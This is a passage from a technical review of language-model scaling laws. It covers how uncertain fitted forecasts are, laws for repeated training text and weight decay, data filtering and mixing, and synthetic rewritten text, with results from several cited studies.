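Careful fitting avoids mistakes like Hoffmann's stopping error, but it leaves much of the uncertainty in place. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla form in the standard way to four published sets of runs, including Delphi and the data recovered by Besiroglu and colleagues. For each set, they then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute required for the same loss.

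Some of that spread comes from imperfect searches for the best-fitting constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei devised a method that divides the possible constants into regions, calculates a limit on how good any fit in each region could be, and discards regions that cannot contain the best fit. They used it to show that the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible. Better searching does not remove the problem, however, because on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best fit still gave compute requirements that differed 75-fold.

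These factors matter less to someone who only wants to predict the loss. Near the floor, a large increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly. Under Besiroglu's refit, 14 times Chinchilla's compute would lower its loss by about 0.06 nats, or 3%. A forecast that is off by 3% on loss can therefore be off by a factor of 14 on the compute needed to reach a given loss.

The usual error bars do not show this. In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that ordinary 95% intervals contained all the larger held-out runs only 61% of the time. Hoffmann's intervals were far too narrow. They put the exponent for the growth of N between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu calculated would require about 600,000 training runs.

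Real held-out runs measure forecast error more directly. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) collected five published sets of language-model runs and held out roughly the top tenth of each by compute. They fitted the Chinchilla form to the remaining runs, and its typical errors on the held-out runs were 2% to 10%. These errors are larger than the 1% to 1.5% change in total loss from doubling the text in the worked example. Part of the error would cancel when a developer compares two forecasts from the same fit, but an error in the data exponent would not.

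The choice of formula also matters, and researchers disagree on the best one. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposed a more complicated law called Farseer, in which the exponents depend on model size, and reported that it extrapolates much better than the Chinchilla form. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted both formulas to the same runs with their own procedure. Farseer did worse than the Chinchilla form on larger models and on larger amounts of text, and about the same when both were larger. A formula with more constants can follow the true curve more closely but is harder to fit, so its ranking may depend on the fitting procedure.

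### What a small grid can determine

The Chinchilla form makes experiments on small models look more informative than they are, because it assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. Videau and colleagues tested this assumption on Farseer's 404 runs, which used models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and between 1 billion and 512 billion tokens. They estimated how the effect of extra text on the loss changes with model size. Under an additive law like Chinchilla's, it would not change at all. They found that it did, and that increasing N and D together usually lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The Chinchilla form was accurate in the middle of the grid but wrong by several percent in the corners, where a model has far too much or too little text for its size.

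Their remedy is one extra constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla form. Any other value makes the effect of additional text depend on model size, as it did in Kaplan's original formula. For a model so large that its size no longer matters, the loss becomes E + B^k/D^(bk), so the data exponent is bk. Comparing exponents across papers or with a theory therefore requires using bk instead of b.

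Videau and colleagues then tested how much of the grid is necessary. They kept only the two edges that take the least compute: small models with many different amounts of text, and many model sizes with little text. For the Farseer runs, this cut the compute from 5.0 × 10^22 to 5.1 × 10^21 operations. They repeated the test on 134 runs of their own, where it cut the compute about fivefold. The table shows the average error on runs with both more parameters and more text than any used in the fit.

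| | Chinchilla form | Form with k |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer runs, full grid | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Farseer runs, edges only | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Their own runs, full grid | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Their own runs, edges only | 14.6% | 1.2% |

When fitted only to the edges, the formula with k predicted the large runs well, but the Chinchilla form predicted them badly. The first set had only seven such runs and the second had three, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the two formulas' errors is too wide to be an accident. When the formulas were fitted to the full Farseer grid, the extra constant made hardly any difference at the largest scale.

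Changing the formula also changes the recommended division of compute between parameters and tokens, which had stayed much the same when the analysis changed. The two formulas recommend ratios of tokens to parameters that differ more as compute grows, reaching a hundredfold difference at the scale of the largest current models. Measurements on smaller models favour the formula with k, but no published grid comes near that scale.

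Even a well-chosen grid describes only the kind of model and text it contains. Bryant and Liu treat a fit as valid for a single architecture, text collection and training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar compute exponents when they repeated part of their study on two other collections, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text. A developer who filters the web more strictly may therefore need new runs. The form also assumes that no text is repeated, but even Chinchilla's training went through the small Wikipedia portion 3.4 times.

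## Scaling experiments on repeated text

A developer who runs out of fresh text can train on the same text again, but the Chinchilla form does not account for this repetition. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several laws that distinguish the number of unique tokens, U, from the total number a model processes, including repeats, D. These laws differ on whether extra compute should go into more epochs or a larger model.

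### Effective data

The first of these laws came from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. The training text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Each smaller training set was a subset of the larger ones, so that runs using different amounts of text differed as little as possible in its content. The researchers recorded each model's loss on held-out text at the end of its run, even if the loss had been lower earlier.

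Let R be the number of repeats, D/U − 1, so that four epochs means R = 3. Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat of the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the repeats gives, to a good approximation, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × K × (1 − e^(−R/K))

The decay constant K sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and its best fit was about 15. D′ then replaces D in the Chinchilla formula.

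| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 U | 1 U |
| 4 | 4 U | 3.7 U |
| 16 | 16 U | 10.5 U |
| 40 | 40 U | 14.9 U |
| No limit | No limit | 16 U |

After 40 epochs, one more pass adds about 7% as much as a pass over fresh text. Epoch AI allowed a factor of five for repetition, which takes just under six epochs to reach.

The top of the table is supported by a direct comparison, in which a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a same-size model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Later papers such as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) still summarise the findings as three thresholds: repeated data works almost as well as new data up to about 4 epochs, brings meaningful gains up to about 16, and stops helping at about 40.

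The first threshold is much more certain than the last. Lovelace and colleagues got a K of 7.8 when they fitted the same formula to their own runs, and 24 when they refitted it to Muennighoff's runs. The two values give nearly the same effective data at four epochs, 3.5 U and 3.8 U, but very different ceilings, 8.8 U and 25 U.

Muennighoff and colleagues treated parameters the same way. In their law, parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U tokens add less and less, with their own decay constant of only 5.3. Extra parameters therefore lost value faster than extra epochs, and the researchers advised spending most additional compute on epochs. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. Under the Chinchilla form, the best allocation was about 8.7 billion parameters and seven epochs, while under their law it was 27% fewer parameters and nearly ten epochs.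 The smaller model had the lower loss, 2.359 against 2.376.

Under this law, the loss can level off but never rise, though it did rise in some of the experiments. In the journal version, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) report that several models trained on 100 million tokens got worse at around 200 epochs and then improved. The researchers left most such runs out of the fit, and the law greatly underestimated the loss of models that deteriorated during training. They suspected that poor training settings caused the rise, and expected better regularisation (any technique that discourages a model from memorising its training text) to prevent it.

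### A penalty for overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training text that do not help it predict new text. Lovelace and colleagues gave overfitting its own term:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P × R × N/U

Here D counts repeated tokens at full value, so repetition keeps lowering the third term. The last term is the price. It grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, and it vanishes when R is zero, which leaves the Chinchilla form. P is the only new constant. A more flexible version has four, and its fitted penalty is

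P × R^1.68 × N^1.35 / U^0.85

Because the exponent on R is above 1, doubling the number of repeats makes the penalty 3.2 times as large.

The researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion tokens of FineWeb, another filtered web collection. The runs that repeated data covered a smaller range, up to 500 million parameters, 800 million unique tokens and 16 epochs. The table applies the four-constant law to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

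| Epochs | Due to limited text | Overfitting penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 3.41 |

The best stopping point is about eight epochs. Going on to 16 doubles the compute and gives a worse model than stopping at four.

On the runs with repetition, Muennighoff's law explained 58% of the variation in loss, the one-constant penalty 95% and the four-constant penalty 99%. The researchers had used these runs to fit the laws. For a harder test, they chose three combinations of unique text and compute, used each law to predict the best model for each combination, and trained all nine models. The table gives the size, epochs and final perplexity of each.

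| Unique tokens, compute | Chinchilla form | Muennighoff's law | Four-constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M, 5 × 10^18 | 280M, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500M, 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500M, 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

Selecting by the penalty law gave the best model each time. In the last two rows, the text stays the same and the compute doubles. A developer following either older law would have used twice the compute and gotten a worse model.

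The nine runs also test the forecasts, since six of the models were larger than any the researchers had trained on repeated text for the fit. With the published constants, the four-constant law predicts every loss to within about 0.04 nats, or 1.4%. Muennighoff's law, fitted to the same runs, is off by as much as 0.26 nats.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) models the same rise in test loss differently, for a small collection of text repeated many times within a larger training mixture. It fits one power law to the training loss, which falls, and another to the gap between training and test loss, which grows.

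### A limit on useful model size

Bryant and Liu started from what should happen at the extremes. In the Chinchilla form, the loss goes to infinity as the training set shrinks to nothing. A real model that has learned nothing can do no worse, on average, than give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Its loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Calling this L₀, their law is

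L = E + (L₀ − E) × x/(1 + x), where x = A/N^a + B/D^b + G × N^g/U^u

When x is small, x/(1 + x) is nearly x, and the law behaves like the Chinchilla form plus an overfitting term. As x grows, the loss levels off at L₀. This ceiling matters mostly for very small training sets, since a useful model's loss is far below it.

The overfitting term depends on N and U but not on the number of epochs. Bryant and Liu define the loss as the lowest value reached at any point in training, because a developer can keep the best saved copy of the model. Extra epochs then cannot hurt, but extra parameters can. For a given amount of unique text and unlimited compute, the law has a best model size:

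N = (a × A × U^u / (g × G))^(1/(a + g))

With the constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to Muennighoff's runs, this is roughly 130 million parameters for 100 million unique tokens, and it grows as U^0.72.

They tested the law on Muennighoff's language-model runs with repeated text and on their own runs, which trained models of 0.3 to 29 million parameters on 10,000 to 500 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, for up to about 5,000 epochs. In each set, they held out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique text. The table gives the typical error on the held-out runs.

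| Held-out runs | Chinchilla form | Muennighoff's law | Bryant and Liu's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff, most compute | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Muennighoff, most text | 10.9% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| TinyStories, most compute | 16.7% | 7.9% | 18.3% |
| TinyStories, most text | 6.3% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

Their law did best in three of the four tests. It did worst at forecasting high-compute runs from low-compute ones on repeated text, which was the task it was meant for. Even a 4.6% error is large here, because at a loss of 2.5 it is more than 0.1 nats, several times the difference that decided Muennighoff's test of more epochs against more parameters.

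### Weight decay

All of these constants depend on how strongly training discourages memorisation. Developers usually discourage it with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Developers commonly set the weight decay coefficient to 0.1.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues challenged this setting in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the amount of unique text, treated compute as unlimited, and tuned the training recipe at each model size to find the lowest loss achievable with that text. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, simply adding epochs and parameters leads to overfitting, while much stronger weight decay lowers the best attainable loss. The best weight decay can be ten or more times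 the usual value.

Lovelace and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their experiments at four settings and fitting the one-constant law to each.

| Weight decay | Overfitting constant P | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. Switching the training text from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu, a more strictly filtered version, lowered P by only 5%.

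Strong weight decay has a cost, visible in the last column. The fitted floor under the loss rises, and with a single epoch the model trained at 1.0 is worse at every level of compute. It pays off only when there is enough compute to repeat the text many times. The law predicts where the change comes. With 250 million unique tokens, a setting of 1.0 should overtake 0.1 at about 3 × 10^18 operations, and with 500 million tokens at about 10^19. The researchers then trained the model their law recommended for each setting:

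| Unique tokens, compute | Perplexity at 0.1 | Perplexity at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 250M, 3 × 10^18 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250M, 5 × 10^18 | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250M, 1 × 10^19 | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500M, 1 × 10^19 | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500M, 3 × 10^19 | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The two settings gave similar results near the predicted crossovers but very different ones beyond them. With 250 million tokens and the usual weight decay, more than tripling the compute brought almost no improvement, so a forecaster would have concluded that the text was exhausted. With strong weight decay, the same text and compute lowered the perplexity by more than a tenth.

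Averaging the predictions of several models is another way to limit the harm from repeating text. In experiments on fixed sets of FineWeb text, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that averaging reduced the rise in loss late in training and moved the best stopping point to a later epoch.

### Scarce text costs a large model more

Xu and colleagues followed Kim's approach and built the tuning into their law. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens of web text. For each of the 20 combinations of model size and token count, they tuned the number of epochs, the weight decay and the learning rate, and kept the lowest loss. The best settings varied widely. The largest model on the least text did best with 16 epochs and a weight decay of 3.2, while the smallest model on the most text did best with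 64 epochs and a weight decay of 0.1.

Cutting the text from 400 to 100 million tokens cost larger models more, which the Chinchilla form cannot represent. The difference presumably arises because a small model cannot absorb everything in the larger training set anyway. Xu and colleagues therefore put model size and unique text inside the same bracket, in a law they call SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^s + B/U^(s/(1+a)))^(a/s)

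This formula has the same form as the one with the extra constant k that Videau and colleagues fitted to fresh text, with U in place of D. But SoftQ needs only five constants, because a theory in which models learn separate skills relates the exponents to one another. With the fitted values, cutting the text from 400 to 100 million tokens raises the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest.

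Xu and colleagues tested SoftQ by fitting it to the three smaller amounts of text and predicting the five losses at 400 million tokens. Its typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form and 0.033 for Muennighoff's law. This is the most accurate of the forecasts for repeated text, but it also extrapolates the least, to only a third more text than the fit had used.

Forecasts over a longer step depend on the data exponent, which is still unsettled. In SoftQ, this exponent is a/(1 + a) for a very large model. Xu's experiments give an exponent of 0.125 and an irreducible loss of 0.31 nats. When Xu and colleagues fitted the same law to Kim's results, which came from the same web collection, the exponent was 0.37 and the irreducible loss 2.44 nats. Halving the reducible loss would take about 260 times as much text with Xu's exponent and 6.5 times as much with Kim's.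 Both fits were close, so the irreducible loss and the exponent are as hard to separate here as in the Chinchilla data.

### More epochs or a larger model

The four laws give different answers to a developer who has used all the available text and still has compute to spend.

| Law | Loss it predicts | Effect of more epochs | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | At the end of the run | Helps less and less | Helps less and less |
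| Lovelace and colleagues | At the end of the run | Eventually hurts | Can hurt when text repeats |
| Bryant and Liu | Lowest during the run | Never hurts | Hurts beyond a certain size |
| SoftQ | Lowest after tuning | Tuned for each model | Always helps |

Some of the conflict comes from the differences listed in the second column. A developer who keeps the best checkpoint need not worry about training for too many epochs, although a checkpoint saved halfway through performs worse because its learning rate schedule didn't finish. Retuning the weight decay for every model reduces the risk from extra parameters.

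The conflict between Muennighoff's law and Lovelace's is harder to explain away, because both predict the loss at the end of the run. Muennighoff's law favours epochs over parameters, while Lovelace's favours larger models and, beyond a certain amount of compute, fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the difference to the constants in the Chinchilla part of Muennighoff's law. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these from Hoffmann's runs on C4, and they explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those single-epoch runs, the figure rose to 99%. The decay constant for extra parameters then rose from 5.3 to 3,294, so extra parameters lost almost no value and Muennighoff's law now favoured parameters over epochs.

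This explains the formula but not Muennighoff's experiment, in which the smaller model won by 0.017 nats in a single pair of runs. Bryant and Liu found that when Muennighoff and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, the median spread between repeats was 0.027 nats, so the smaller model's win could be chance. Lovelace's choices beat the Chinchilla form's by 0.025 to 0.14 nats, and retraining two of the team's models changed their losses by about 0.002 nats or less. The evidence for larger models is therefore stronger, but it comes from datasets of 250 to 500 million tokens, whereas Muennighoff's test used 25 billion.

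Xu's experiments are evidence against a fixed limit on useful model size. With 100 million unique tokens, for which Bryant and Liu's constants give a best size of about 130 million parameters, the tuned loss fell from 3.47 at 140 million parameters to 3.37 at 664 million and 3.34 at 1.4 billion. Even with the usual weight decay, the loss was still falling at 664 million parameters once Xu and colleagues had tuned the number of epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that well-regularised models would stop improving with size but would not get worse.

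Unlike the other laws, Bryant and Liu's can also be used to decide whether to buy more text. When a budget is divided optimally, the last dollar spent on text, epochs or parameters lowers the loss by the same amount. In an example with made-up overfitting constants, making text a thousand times more expensive relative to compute moves the best plan from about 3 epochs over 120 billion tokens to 1,250 epochs over 0.9 billion. Only the direction of the change is informative, and even that depends on the assumption that hundreds of epochs do no harm.

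### Masked inputs and diffusion models

The models so far are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from those before it. A diffusion language model learns instead to fill in tokens hidden at random places in a passage. The hidden places change at every epoch, so the model never sees quite the same exercise twice, and several studies suggested that this makes better use of scarce text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) made the case most directly, using Muennighoff's effective-data formula to compare how much the two kinds of model get from repetition. Xu and colleagues noticed that the comparisons had used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds. They repeated the contest on 100 million tokens with weak and strong weight decay:

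| Loss by number of parameters | 140M | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weak weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weak weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With weak weight decay, diffusion won at every size. Strong weight decay improved both kinds of model and removed diffusion's advantage. The figure for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the last two rows do not prove that autoregressive models are better. Xu and colleagues also tuned the strong weight decay only on autoregressive models. The difference in compute is clearer. With weak weight decay, the 257-million-parameter diffusion model took 483 epochs to reach its lowest loss, while the strongly regularised autoregressive model of the same size took 16.

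Random masking may still be useful within autoregressive training. Xu and colleagues made a second copy of each training passage, hid a random share of its tokens, from none to half, and trained the model to predict the next token in both copies. They gave the loss on the masked copy 0.4 times the weight of the loss on the original. Hiding tokens should make it harder for the model to reproduce a familiar passage from memory.

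When added to strong weight decay, masking lowered the loss by about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. It also helped at all five sizes on a collection of mostly computer code, without new tuning. Under the SoftQ law, the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text for collections of 200 to 400 million tokens. This estimate depends heavily on the law used. At 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla form gives 1.06 times and a simpler relative of SoftQ gives 1.47.

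The effect on tasks is less clear. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, or from slightly below chance (about 50%) to slightly above it. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 58% to 60%.

### From small collections to frontier training sets

The largest collection that Muennighoff and colleagues repeated held 88 billion tokens, about 0.27% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion. The largest in the newer experiments were far smaller, with 800 million tokens for Lovelace, 500 million for TinyStories and 400 million for Xu, or about 0.0024% down to 0.0012% of DeepSeek's total.

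The models in these experiments were also large relative to their training text. Xu's largest had 14 parameters for every unique token in the smallest collection, and Lovelace's 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four, compared with about 0.05 for a compute-optimal model trained on fresh text. If the ratio of parameters to unique tokens determines how much a model overfits at a given number of epochs, frontier models should overfit less than these did.

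Lovelace's one-constant penalty depends only on the number of repeats and the ratio N/U, while the four-constant version also grows when N and U increase together. Both can be compared with Muennighoff's four-epoch run, which had 8.7 billion parameters and 44 billion tokens and used 55 times as much text as Lovelace's largest repeated collection. Repetition raised the loss in that run by 0.5%, or about 0.012 nats. The one-constant version predicts 0.014 nats and the four-constant version predicts 0.038, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and training settings.

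The gap between the one-constant and four-constant versions widens with scale. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text corresponds roughly to training a model with 15 trillion parameters on three passes through 100 trillion unique tokens. For that run, the one-constant version gives a penalty of 0.007 nats, which a developer could ignore. The four-constant version, which fits the small runs better, gives 0.6 nats, more than the difference between the best and worst models in Lovelace's nine test runs.

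## Experiments that change the data: filtering, mixing and synthetic text

A developer who is short of text can also change the data by filtering the web more strictly or more loosely, mixing scarce text with plentiful text, or having a language model rewrite existing text. Any of these steps can change the constants in a scaling law and make an existing forecast wrong. The size of the error depends on which constants change.

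Suppose a new filter either lowers the coefficient B by a fifth or raises the data exponent b by 0.05. Dividing the new data term by the old one gives

Lower coefficient: (0.8 × B/D^b) ÷ (B/D^b) = 0.8

Higher exponent: (B/D^(b + 0.05)) ÷ (B/D^b) = 1/D^0.05

In the first case, the data term is 20% smaller at every amount of text, so a forecaster can measure the change in one small run and shift the old curve down. In the second, the ratio depends on D. Two collections that give the same loss at 10 billion tokens would differ by 29% in the data term at 10 trillion. A forecaster could not detect this from any single small run and would have to measure the whole curve again.

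### Filters change the exponent

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They built QualityPajama, a set of 23 datasets from one web crawl. Fourteen differ in how the researchers filtered the pages, and nine contain text that a language model wrote. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, each for one epoch, and fitted the Chinchilla form separately for each dataset.

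The table follows the main sequence of filters. The last column applies the formula 2^(1/b) to the published exponents.

| Dataset | a | b | Text needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 0.351 | 0.254 | 15 times as much |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.434 | 0.198 | 33 times |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 0.410 | 0.195 | 35 times |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 0.350 | 0.209 | 27 times |
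| Near-duplicates also removed | 0.339 | 0.239 | 18 times |

The exponents for model size and data both changed, and cleaner text did not always make loss fall faster. Removing offensive pages made loss fall faster as model size increased but more slowly as the amount of text increased. After that step, a developer who still used the starting collection's data exponent would estimate only half the text needed to halve the data term.

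Curves with different slopes can cross, and many of these did, so the dataset that gives the best results in small runs may not do so in large ones. Changing the text apparently also changes the best division of compute between parameters and tokens, which reanalysing Hoffmann's runs hardly affected. Extrapolated to the compute of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between filters by a factor of up to 182. That is about 20,000 times the compute of the largest possible run on the filtered sets.

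Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation between the coefficient B and the exponent b was 0.96, so a steeper curve nearly always came with a larger coefficient. Much of this is probably arithmetic. B is the value of the data term at a single token, so if two curves give similar losses over the measured range, the steeper one must have a larger B. Ardalani and colleagues instead describe the relationship as a tension between the two.

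Unstable fits could also produce different exponents from similar data. When Ardalani and colleagues examined 299 pairs of training and test sets, the standard fit put the irreducible loss below 0.1 in 59% of them, which is implausibly low for text. The problem was worst on code and academic papers, which differ most from web pages. Refitting the curves with a penalty that pulled the irreducible loss towards a value calculated from word frequencies cut the share of implausibly low values to 3.3%, and the differences between filters remained. So the exponents probably do differ between filters, though their exact values depend on the fit. The unfiltered crawl text used as the baseline for the machine-written datasets had a data exponent of 0.32, higher than any in the table. Those runs used up to 200 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, which may explain part of the gap.

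Removing duplicates seems to give the most benefit for the amount of text discarded. Exact deduplication kept 83% of the text and, according to the fitted curves, cut the compute needed to reach a given loss a hundredfold. This estimate compares projected curves, not two runs that reached the same loss, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

### How much past progress came from data

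If better text can change the curve this much, it may account for some of the progress usually credited to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress comes from data quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this idea by separating the effects of data and algorithms. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which gathered pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

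Patel and Han compared models by their combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by loss, because the training text varied. At 10^19 operations, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and the newer models a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were mostly independent, since the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

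These runs were very small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so a run of that size would not repeat any text. The 12-fold gain therefore measures the benefit of choosing better text when text is plentiful, and a developer running out of text has less to choose from.

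Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have more room to absorb weaker text. Strict filtering would also force a large model to train on the same text for dozens of epochs. They also think small runs understate the value of model research, much of which went into making huge runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. They repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise in the benchmark scores, but some remained. Like QualityPajama, their experiment shows that the training text matters a great deal at small scale, but it doesn't show whether the 12-fold gain would persist at 10^26 operations.

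### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

Often only one kind of text is scarce. A developer who wants a good German model might have little German text but almost unlimited English, and can train on both, repeating the German text but not the English. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* covers more than 2,000 such training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia or high-quality web pages.

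Let U be the number of unique tokens of scarce text and h its share of the D tokens processed. The model passes over the scarce text hD/U times, so the number of repeats, R, is hD/U − 1. The law applies Muennighoff's effective-data formula to the scarce part only:

D′ = (1 − h)D + t × U × (1 + K × (1 − e^(−R/K)))

The constant t sets how much a scarce token is worth relative to a plentiful one. For a model of fixed size, the loss on the scarce kind of text is then

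L = E + B/D′^b + c × h

where c is a penalty for giving the scarce text a large share. The plentiful text never loses value, so effective data keeps growing after the repeats have stopped helping.

The best number of passes over the repeated text rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. When a model repeats all its text, only about four passes are nearly harmless. The repeated text's best share of the training tokens was often small. With 50 million German tokens, it was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. In runs of about 100 tokens per parameter, both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German text. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached lower losses.

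The researchers tested the law by fitting it to the first half of training and predicting the loss in the second half. They also fitted a version that included model size to the smaller models and predicted the loss of the largest. The table gives the share of the variation in loss that each law explained, with more weight on runs that repeated the scarce text often.

| | German | Mathematics | High-quality web | Wikipedia and papers |
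|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half, mixture law | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Second half, repeats counted as fresh | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Largest model, mixture law | 0.65 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Largest model, repeats counted as fresh | 0.59 | 0.71 | – | – |

The law predicts well for longer runs of the same model but only moderately well for a larger model, where it is barely more accurate than a law that ignores repetition. The shares calculated from it are useful but imprecise. In a typical case, using the calculated share wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share found by experiment, and in the worst tenth of cases it wasted at least 76%. Ignoring repetition wasted 88% in a typical case.

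The same paper directly compares strict and loose filtering. The researchers scored web pages for quality and treated the top 1%, or 26 million tokens, as the scarce text. They relaxed the threshold to include more pages. The top 5% was best for short runs, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The best filter thus depends on how long the model will train, which is another reason why choosing a dataset based on a small run can lead to the wrong choice.

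Mixing helps when one kind of text is scarce, such as Nepali or medical text. It helps less when good text of every kind runs short, because it depends on a supply of fresh data.

### Rewritten text

A language model can produce more training text by rewriting existing pages or writing new ones. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on unfiltered web pages, pages rewritten to imitate Wikipedia, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and machine-written textbooks. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote all the synthetic text.

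Rewritten pages alone were no better than the originals, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Mixtures did better, and when the training set was large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. Text generated by a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain.

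Kang and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each mixture. Curves fitted on up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within 0.41% on average, and curves fitted on models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the loss at 3 billion to within 0.30%. These short-range forecasts are accurate, but the estimates of irreducible loss, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size, are less reliable. The fits gave nearly every dataset with synthetic text a lower irreducible loss than web text alone. But in QualityPajama, which many of the same researchers built, a mixture with two-thirds question-and-answer text has a fitted irreducible loss of 1.53, higher than the 1.42 for the web text.

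A separate curve for every mixture also gives no forecast for a mixture that nobody has tried. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, put the share of rewritten text, w, into the law itself:

L = E(w) + A/N^a + B/D^b + repetition penalty

The penalty, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, counts only repeats of the natural text. The floor E(w) has the form

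E(w) = E₀ − s × log(1 − m × w) − v × log(1 − n × (1 − w))

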